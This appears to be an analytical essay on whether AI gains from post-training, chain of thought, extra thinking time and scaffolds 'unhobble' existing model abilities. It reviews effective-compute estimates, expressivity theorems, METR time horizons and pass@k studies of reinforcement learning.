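Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute. More training tends to improve a model on most tasks, while an enhancement often helps in only one domain.

They count chain of thought, majority voting and picking the best of several answers as fairly general. Agent scaffolds can improve planning and error correction, which are useful in many fields. But learning to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic, and training a second model to check mathematical solutions helps only with mathematics. They expect that developers could often build something similar for another domain, such as a checker for biology experiments. This would support the weak reading of Aschenbrenner's argument, in which gains spread because people repeat the work in each field.

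Aschenbrenner reports the gains as 5 to 30 times "on many benchmarks" but omits the survey's warning about domains. He concedes in *Situational Awareness* that it is "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale", and his graph of effective compute shows only base models. Yet in the same sentence as that concession, he judges the gains to be roughly as large as the growth in compute and in efficiency. That comparison treats a factor of ten on a coding test as equivalent to a training run ten times as large, although the two often differ, according to the survey.

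The survey is also weakest on agent scaffolds, the improvements Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on most. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many of them because a bare language model cannot browse the web or run code, however much compute went into its training, so there is no C′ from which to calculate a gain. Aschenbrenner also cites results from METR, which avoid this problem by reporting success rates directly. On METR's agent tasks, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% as a base model to 20% with the post-training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. These results show the combined effect of several changes to one base model, though only on one organisation's tasks.

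### How reliable the figures are

Some features of the survey's method push its estimates up, even where it reports them as lower bounds. It draws on one paper for each enhancement and generally keeps the highest figure that a benchmark supports. Researchers who propose a technique also have a reason to choose benchmarks that favor it.

The estimated gain from chain of thought varies widely with the models and tests used. The figure of 9 comes from comparing PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. The larger one had too little training for its size, so the extra compute improved it less than it should have, which inflated the estimate. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeat the estimate with a different family of models and find gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. Most of these seven involved little mathematics, where chain of thought helps most, but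 one tested logical reasoning and still showed a gain of only 1.3. The eighth was a mathematical test. Without chain of thought, the larger model did worse on it than the smaller one, so the method could not express the gain as compute and produced a meaningless 0.05, even though chain of thought had raised the larger model's score by more than ten percentage points.

### Whether the gains add up

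Multiplying the gains in the table may mislead, because the figures come from different tests and some of the techniques overlap. The lower bounds for Toolformer, chain of thought, LATS and the second model that chooses answers multiply to 20 × 9 × 10 × 26 = 46,800. This is nearly five orders of magnitude, about as much as Aschenbrenner's estimate for the whole growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when developers combine enhancements for the same task, but they had too little data to check. Eli and Joel, who extended the survey for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how fast such gains grow over time. They got only very rough numbers and called for experiments on how well enhancements combine.

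Experiments of that kind now exist for pretraining. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the improvements together gave 7.9x. Measured in orders of magnitude, the combined gain was about a third smaller than expected.

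They also found that a gain can depend on the size of the training run. A single multiplier makes sense only if an improvement lifts scores equally at every scale. If scores instead rise more steeply with compute, the multiplier keeps growing. Suppose that an improvement makes no difference at compute C₀ and that, above this point, it increases the slope from k to k′. The gain at compute C is then

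(C / C₀)^(k′/k − 1).

A slope 25% steeper gives a gain of 10 when C is 10,000 times C₀, and a gain of 100 when C is 100 million times C₀. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the simpler assumption to measure algorithmic progress, acknowledges this possibility but leaves estimating its size to future work.

Gundlach and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was a factor of 7.9 at a low level of performance and 29 at a higher one, and they estimate about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The rate of progress can even depend on which older model is used for comparison. They calculate that the efficiency of a later kind of Transformer, called mixture-of-experts, grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers.

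The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for modern models are long extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the pattern may partly reflect developers looking for methods that suit the ever larger training runs they expect. The experiments also left out post-training and scaffolds. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds no work that gives the gain from post-training as a clean function of compute. It says reinforcement learning on reasoning probably depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

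### The dispute over a single scale

Critics of *Situational Awareness* complained that its OOMs (orders of magnitude) refer variously to computing power, better algorithms and ability, and that nobody can measure the total. A defender can reply that the unit is always the same, because each improvement is counted as the training compute that would have had the same effect. This answers the charge of ambiguity but doesn't provide a single conversion rate, and the survey found very different rates from one benchmark to the next.

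*What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) offers a more modest defence, accepting that a single number for effective compute misses some nuance but still finding it useful as a baseline. It also points out that reinforcement learning and scaffolds can improve a model's work without making it better at predicting text. Measuring only prediction misses those gains, so leaving unhobbling out of the total also has a drawback.

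Some forecasters have gone further than Aschenbrenner and combined the gains from pretraining and post-training into a single growth rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in effective compute from pretraining at more than tenfold a year. It then multiplies this by 3 for post-training, based on an informal estimate from Anthropic, for a total of more than thirtyfold a year. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Anthropic gave no reasoning for its estimate and that too little public data exists to work out a trend for post-training.

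Ho's best guess is that better algorithms and data, including those used in post-training, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That is twice as many orders of magnitude a year as Aschenbrenner allowed for efficiency alone, which fits Aschenbrenner's view that unhobbling adds a great deal. But Ho thinks much of the progress may come from better training data, some of it aimed at the tasks developers want models to do well. He also notes that the idea of effective compute breaks down when a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Davidson and colleagues had credited one such model, Orca, with a roughly tenfold gain, while noting that the technique cannot improve the largest models because they have no better model to learn from.

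### A newer estimate for reasoning models

The best case for a broad gain came after Aschenbrenner wrote. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of earlier OpenAI models, finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divides that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the result was about 9 times as much compute. Across several models and three tests of mathematics and science, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

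For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the authors attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. By this rough estimate, writing 10 to 20 times as many tokens helped about as much as tripling the training compute. Aschenbrenner had hoped for a better rate. In the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra thinking can replace one of training, and he wrote that if language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude of extra thinking might be equivalent to three of training. The Claude figure is too uncertain to refute him, since the authors had few data points and had to guess that Claude 3.7 was an earlier model with reasoning training added.

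The breadth of the improvement matters more for his argument than its size. When the authors compared reasoning models with their predecessors across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, most scores rose by more than five percentage points. Only about 10% of the tests showed essentially no improvement, including tests of writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken. The authors conclude that reasoning training has had a wider effect than many earlier enhancements. They suspect that developers find it harder to train for creative writing because stories are harder to grade than math problems. They also note that most benchmarks consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, the kind of task reasoning models do best.

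## Time to think: mathematical limits and prompting experiments

Part of the improvement in reasoning models comes from the text they write before they answer. Lack of time to think is the best-supported limit on Aschenbrenner's list, because theorists can prove that a model cannot solve some problems if it has to answer at once.

Today's language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, using the results of the layer below. The number of layers stays the same however long the question is, so a model that must answer immediately performs a fixed number of sequential steps. If it writes something first, the model adds each new token to the input and runs the whole stack again, so later passes can build on earlier results.

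### A puzzle with five cups

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time.

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 5 | A E B D C |

A person can follow a thousand swaps by writing down the order of the items after each one, because each step requires only the previous order and the next swap. A transformer can do the same by writing out each order.

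Without notes, the model has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could work out the joint effect of the first and second swaps, the third and fourth, and so on, all in parallel, then keep combining the results in pairs. A thousand swaps take about ten rounds, and a million take about twenty. Longer sequences need more rounds, but the model has a fixed number of layers. With four cups, mathematical shortcuts keep the number of rounds fixed. Theorists believe five is the smallest number of cups with no such shortcut.

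### What the theorems establish

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of length n. Earlier research had shown that a transformer that writes none can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. The cup puzzle lies outside TC⁰ if a widely believed but unproved conjecture holds. Their main result is

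TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The middle term is the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing t(n) tokens. The left half means that a transformer can imitate any computation that takes t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The right half means that it cannot solve a problem that needs much more memory than the tokens it writes provide.

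The benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. If it grows logarithmically, so that an input a thousand times longer gets about ten more steps, the transformer gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can solve the cup puzzle and any other task that consists of tracking which of a fixed set of states something is in. If it grows as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as efficiently solvable. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for that many steps would probably be impractical.

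Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can evaluate any circuit of T logic gates in T written steps, by computing one gate at a time and writing down the result. They also allowed for the rounding that real hardware does after each operation, which makes the limit on immediate answers stricter. A transformer of fixed depth and precision cannot immediately tell whether a long enough string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. This limit does not depend on any unproved conjecture, and a chain of thought as long as the string removes it.

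Feng and colleagues (2023) had already shown, as Merrill and Sabharwal note, that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve otherwise. A survey from August 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, reports that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that written steps take them beyond it. Transformers can also take extra steps without writing them down. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes research on transformers that run the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. These transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Writing out steps is therefore one way to give a model the sequential computation that an immediate answer lacks.

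### Why a possible computation may go unlearned

The positive theorems prove that some setting of a transformer's parameters would solve a problem, but not that training will find it. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a model may not learn to use its steps effectively. The positive theorems also assume a slightly idealised transformer. The negative theorems apply more directly to trained models, since training cannot teach a model to do what no setting of its parameters can do. But they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A model with a hundred layers has, in principle, enough layers for the ten rounds that a thousand swaps require, so the theorems don't prove that it will fail on any particular puzzle of that length.

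Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks, including combining a series of rearrangements of five items. On that task, models trained to give only the answer were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Another group was also trained with the correct intermediate orders but could not write them out and read them back. It did no better on most versions of the task, so the extra information was not enough. Models trained to write out the intermediate orders did well, even with few layers.

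These results support the claim that the constraint is real, but they do not show that the models had a hidden ability. The researchers designed each chain of thought by hand and trained the models to produce it, so the models needed training in what to write as well as room to write it.

### The early prompting experiments

Large pretrained models had already learned some of this. In 2022 Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples, with their reasoning, into the prompt of Google's largest PaLM model. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from about 18% to 57%. Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the question, which raised an OpenAI model's score on one arithmetic test from 17.7% to 78.7%.

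This is some of the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's strong reading, in which a change releases an ability the model already has. The parameters stayed the same, the added sentence contained no arithmetic, and there was a known reason why the model might have been unable to show the ability before.

Li and colleagues cite two further findings that help to explain the effect. Worked examples can help even when their reasoning contains mistakes, so the model is not just copying a correct method from the prompt. But when Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots as long as the working would have been, it did no better than when it answered directly. Extra passes helped only when the model wrote down something the next pass could use.

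### Tasks that gain little from more thought

In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought improved performance a lot on mathematics and logic, but much less on other kinds of task. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, models did almost as well without it unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

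This pattern fits the theory, because later steps in a long calculation depend on intermediate results, while a question about which treaty ended a war mostly requires the model to know the answer. The results also limit what the early experiments can support, since a prompt that releases an ability to calculate may do little to help a lawyer choose an argument.

Sprague and colleagues tested models that developers had not yet trained to reason at length. Epoch AI found that the reasoning models that followed made gains on most of its benchmarks, but it compared different models rather than the same model with more and less time to think. The newest results on judgment also lack that comparison. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a November 2026 METR update that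 included open-ended tasks from AI research. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But the models are improving at such work. METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the best a year earlier. Neither comparison isolates the effect of thinking time, so it is unclear how much the longer reasoning contributed, or whether even more would close the gap with people.

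### Aschenbrenner's exchange rate

Aschenbrenner expected extra thinking to help with every kind of work. In *Situational Awareness* he converted tokens into working time, assuming 100 tokens a minute and 40 hours a week.

| Tokens a model can use well | Equivalent human work | Increase in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (ChatGPT in mid-2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
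| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

He based his estimate of the bottom row's effect on a 2021 study by Jones of programs that play Hex. In that study, 1.2 OOMs of thinking could replace one OOM of training, so four OOMs of thinking would replace 4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3 OOMs of training. He rounded this to three, which he compared very roughly to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

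Hex is a favourable case because a program can try out moves on an exact copy of the board, and the rules determine who has won. An employee writing a strategy for a client has no exact copy of the situation to test it on and no rules that determine whether it worked. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet implies that thinking replaces training at a much lower rate. If this rate held over the whole range, four OOMs of thinking would replace between 1.5 and 2 OOMs of training.

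The first step down the table was probably the easiest, because Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

### How far the time horizons have risen

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. In January she had forecast a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. Less than two years earlier, Aschenbrenner had placed ChatGPT at a few minutes in his table, where 12 hours falls between the half-workday and workweek rows.

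The exact figure is uncertain because METR's tests contain few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those are estimates. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 12 hours into about 5 or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

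Even an exact time horizon would not measure how much thinking time helps a model. METR notes that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Newer models also differ from older ones in pretraining, later training and often scaffolds. The rise in horizons fits Aschenbrenner's forecast, but it cannot confirm his explanation.

Horizons may be much shorter outside such tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores and compared it with internal data from OpenAI and Google. His figure was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its staff's tasks and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. Naam used a stricter standard of 80% success, and his 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection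 he discusses in an addendum. Still, a gap this large makes it risky to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On September 8, 2026 OpenAI published a result that used far more test-time compute than anything in Aschenbrenner's table. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

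If every agent worked throughout, the run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work. Even at the human pace of 100 tokens a minute, that would be about 5.3 billion tokens, a thousand times the figure in the bottom row of the table. Extra computation at answering time can clearly help with more than homework problems.

However, the century was divided among 10,000 agents, none of which could have worked for more than 88 hours. Running that many side by side mainly widens the search. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Agents that build on each other's findings do more than widen the search, but their combined hours are still weak evidence of how long a single agent can keep a project on course.

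The problem also suits a wide search unusually well, because a computer can identify a sound proof even if every other agent fails. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did less of the thinking than the size of the run suggests.

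### Whether benchmarks give models enough time

Most tests give models far less to work with. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), Joel Becker of METR argues that this makes models look weaker than they are. He proposes giving a model "adequate" labour, meaning that it can keep using tokens until its score stops rising or, where cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task.

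He was himself surprised by the results on RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. He and his colleagues expected models such as o1-preview to soon stop improving, but scores kept rising as they collected more attempts. A single long attempt does tend to level off, but a scaffold can avoid this by running many shorter attempts and keeping the best, because agents on RE-Bench can usually see their score as they work.

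Becker finds similar gaps between human and AI effort elsewhere:

- On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate machine-learning papers, people with PhDs scored about twice as high as the best AI agent but had four times as long. That may have been fair in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours, but he expects models from a year later to make better use of the time.
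- On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, each task would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in wages. The agents spend a few dollars at most.
- On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a base model, but several leading ones stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher.

In the first two cases, more generous budgets might reveal ability that the models already have, which supports Aschenbrenner. PostTrainBench is more ambiguous because the agents had time left and did not use it, and knowing when to continue is part of working independently. Longer runs also scored higher, but this doesn't prove that forcing an agent to continue would help, since an agent may work longer because it has found something promising.

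A commenter on Becker's post objected that repeated attempts bring logarithmic returns at best, so each equal improvement takes several times as many attempts as the one before. Becker expects extra tokens to help most with large software projects that can be split into parts and with experiments that benefit from trying many cheap options. He says METR does not yet know where the limits are.

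## Training experiments: does further training release an ability or add one?

Aschenbrenner's figures for GPT-4 on METR's agent tasks come from a March 2024 METR study. METR tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, writing small programs and answering hard science questions. The success rate rose from 5% for the base model to 30% for the version OpenAI released in June 2023, with much the same simple scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code. METR then changed the scaffold's prompt format, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. Together these changes added 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

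About three quarters of the rise therefore came from OpenAI's post-training, which helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. *Situational Awareness* counts the whole rise as unhobbling, but the study supports a claim about post-training much more strongly than one about scaffolds. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to get dramatically better performance from a model once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

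Both figures may be misleading. METR chose tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents and kept some groups of tasks only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its 5% score may be too low and the estimated effect of post-training too high. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service and left out several obvious techniques. More thorough work on the scaffold might have added more than 8 points.

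The study also does not show whether post-training released an ability or added one. A base model may fail to repair a server because it does not know how, or because it starts producing unrelated text before it has issued the right commands. Training releases an ability if it only keeps the model on task, and adds one if it teaches the model how to make the repair. To tell which happened, researchers need to estimate the best the base model can do.

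### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual estimate is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100, or 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). It looks incapable if only its first answer counts, even though someone who can check a hundred answers will usually find a correct one.

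Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so its pass@16, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%. A high pass@k is therefore evidence of ability only where a lucky correct answer is unlikely, as with a program that has to pass many tests, or where someone checks the reasoning as well as the answer.

In practice researchers make n attempts, more than k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

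1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is about 53%.

### Base models given hundreds of tries

Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on it, and many people assumed it taught models new ways to reason.

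Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models at large values of k before and after the training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
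|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than doubled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank. Yue and colleagues also found that trained models did better with one attempt and base models did better with many when they tested other models with up to 32 billion parameters, programming problems, and mathematics problems with pictures. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

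Guessing does not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. Guessing also seems unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

They also tested distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. Post-training can therefore extend a model's abilities when the training data contains solutions from a better model. Aschenbrenner groups both methods under "unhobbling".

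Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which favours answers that were already likely under the base model. Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and a single continuation, while the second has a probability of 60%, split evenly among three continuations. Ordinary sampling will usually choose the second opening, but even squaring the probabilities gives the first a score of 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the first becomes likelier. There are too many possible answers to list, so the method writes one, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, and tends to keep versions with a higher probability under the model.

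A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 49.6% on 500 competition problems with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test outside the domain of that training, it scored 57.3% with power sampling and 53.7% after reinforcement learning. Power sampling used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling but no answer key, so all its answers came from the base model.

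In the same experiment, just making the base model's sampling less random raised its score to 69.0%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one from reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent gain from training therefore arises because the base model is usually sampled too randomly in such comparisons, which lowers its score.

### Knowing when to use a skill

Power sampling worked less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 120 contest problems on which reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%, and found no consistent gain. They then generated answers with the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which happened at about 4% of positions. This mixture scored 18.4%, recovering about nine tenths of the gain from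 reinforcement learning.

The trained model began its answers with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word, with no other changes, recovered 35% of the gain. Like "Let's think step by step", the word contains no mathematics, so this part of the improvement looks like the release of an existing ability. The trained model's later token choices contributed more. Simple rules, such as inserting words like "Wait" at fixed points or using the base model's own most likely token where the two models differed, did not reproduce the benefit of those choices. Each token taken from the trained model also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the answers became nearly twice as long.

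On this evidence, the base model could carry out nearly all the steps but was bad at choosing among them. Venhoff and colleagues came to a similar view in 2025. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that Venhoff's group found that training mainly teaches models when to use forms of reasoning, such as backtracking, that base models already have.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied how models learn this kind of choice in a controlled setting, using arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which is easier to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easier to find by working backwards. The researchers taught one group of models only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third both methods at random.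 All three groups scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward models levelled off at about 60% and the backward models at about 50%, while the models taught both methods learned to match the method to the problem and reached at least 95%. The methods themselves also improved with practice on harder problems, but the researchers saw no new method appear.

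As with the password-locked models, the researchers had put the hidden ability there themselves, so the result may not apply to commercial models. It is also debatable whether learning when to use a skill counts as release, because knowing when to use it can be part of the ability. For example, a doctor who knows every treatment but not when to prescribe each one is not competent.

### Finishing on time and getting it right

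A trained model may also score higher simply because it finishes more of its answers. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models on mathematics and physics with the models their reinforcement learning started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing more answers within the token limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts.

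Under tight token limits, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. On one group of problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. Here the training had mostly taught the models to be brief, and raising the limit improved scores more than the training did.

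When the starting model already had enough room, the gain came from reliability. Reliability on physics rose for all 16 of these models, by about three points on average, although most had been trained almost entirely on mathematics. This is modest transfer to a neighbouring subject. Solving new problems added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up on closer examination.

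All of Yang's starting models had already learned to reason at length, some by distillation. The study therefore measures what the last stage of training adds and cannot show what pretraining alone supplied.

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can improve at mathematics when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness, including random ones. Yang lists these "spurious rewards" among the methods that reproduce much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The improvement is surprising evidence for release, because a model cannot learn mathematics from a random reward, which contains no information about it.

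Real rewards may still teach a model something, even if meaningless ones also raise its score. A meaningless reward might work by changing the length or format of the answers, or by bringing out solutions to problems that were in the pretraining data. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie compared two kinds of training on three small models. Training that only made the models' already likely answers more likely gave limited gains and was unstable. Adding a reward for correct answers gave larger gains and steadier learning.

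### Evidence that training adds skills

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, more of it should not help the model solve new kinds of problem. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model for much longer than usual, in a project called ProRL, expanded the set of problems it could solve. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, and found that its whole gain on physics at its own token limit came from finishing more of its answers. That result depends partly on which problems count as unsolved by the starting model. If they include problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes ran out of tokens on, ProRL v2's gain from new problems is 6.7 points.

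Experiments with invented tasks avoid some of this difficulty, because researchers can control what the model knew beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a string, and another might double each letter. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two functions in a row. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two functions. The skill of combining functions also transferred to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the text of the same examples produced none of these results.

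Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, and that it had to practise some combining. They also object to how others use pass@k, because if a base model already solves most of a test within a few hundred attempts, the test leaves little room to detect anything that training added.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar experiment with rules for rewriting symbols, in which the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Yue and colleagues did not find this result in mathematics.

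Other experiments show limits to this kind of learning. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills, often scoring above 69%, but struggled with problems that needed two of them together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models could combine separately learned skills more successfully in programming. The paper suggests that this is because the parts of a program fit together like modules, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect them. In both studies, models' scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a kind of solution they had not practised.

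### The edge of competence

The two sets of results may be compatible. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built small models (100 million parameters) from scratch so that they could control every stage of training. The models learned from word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

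Reinforcement learning on problems within the original range raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. When the researchers trained the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42%. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not extend the models' range in this way.

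The training method explains much of this pattern. Most of these studies used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each result with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the results give the model nothing to learn from. With eight attempts per group, about 15% of groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 2%, but only about one group in 125,000 does when the rate is one in a million. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a consensus along these lines, in which training sharpens skills that a model already has and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

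Zhang, Neubig and Yue also changed the setting of the problems while keeping the arithmetic the same, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it, even though half of the practice problems used that setting. When simple examples of the setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, the model learned to solve even the longest problems in it.

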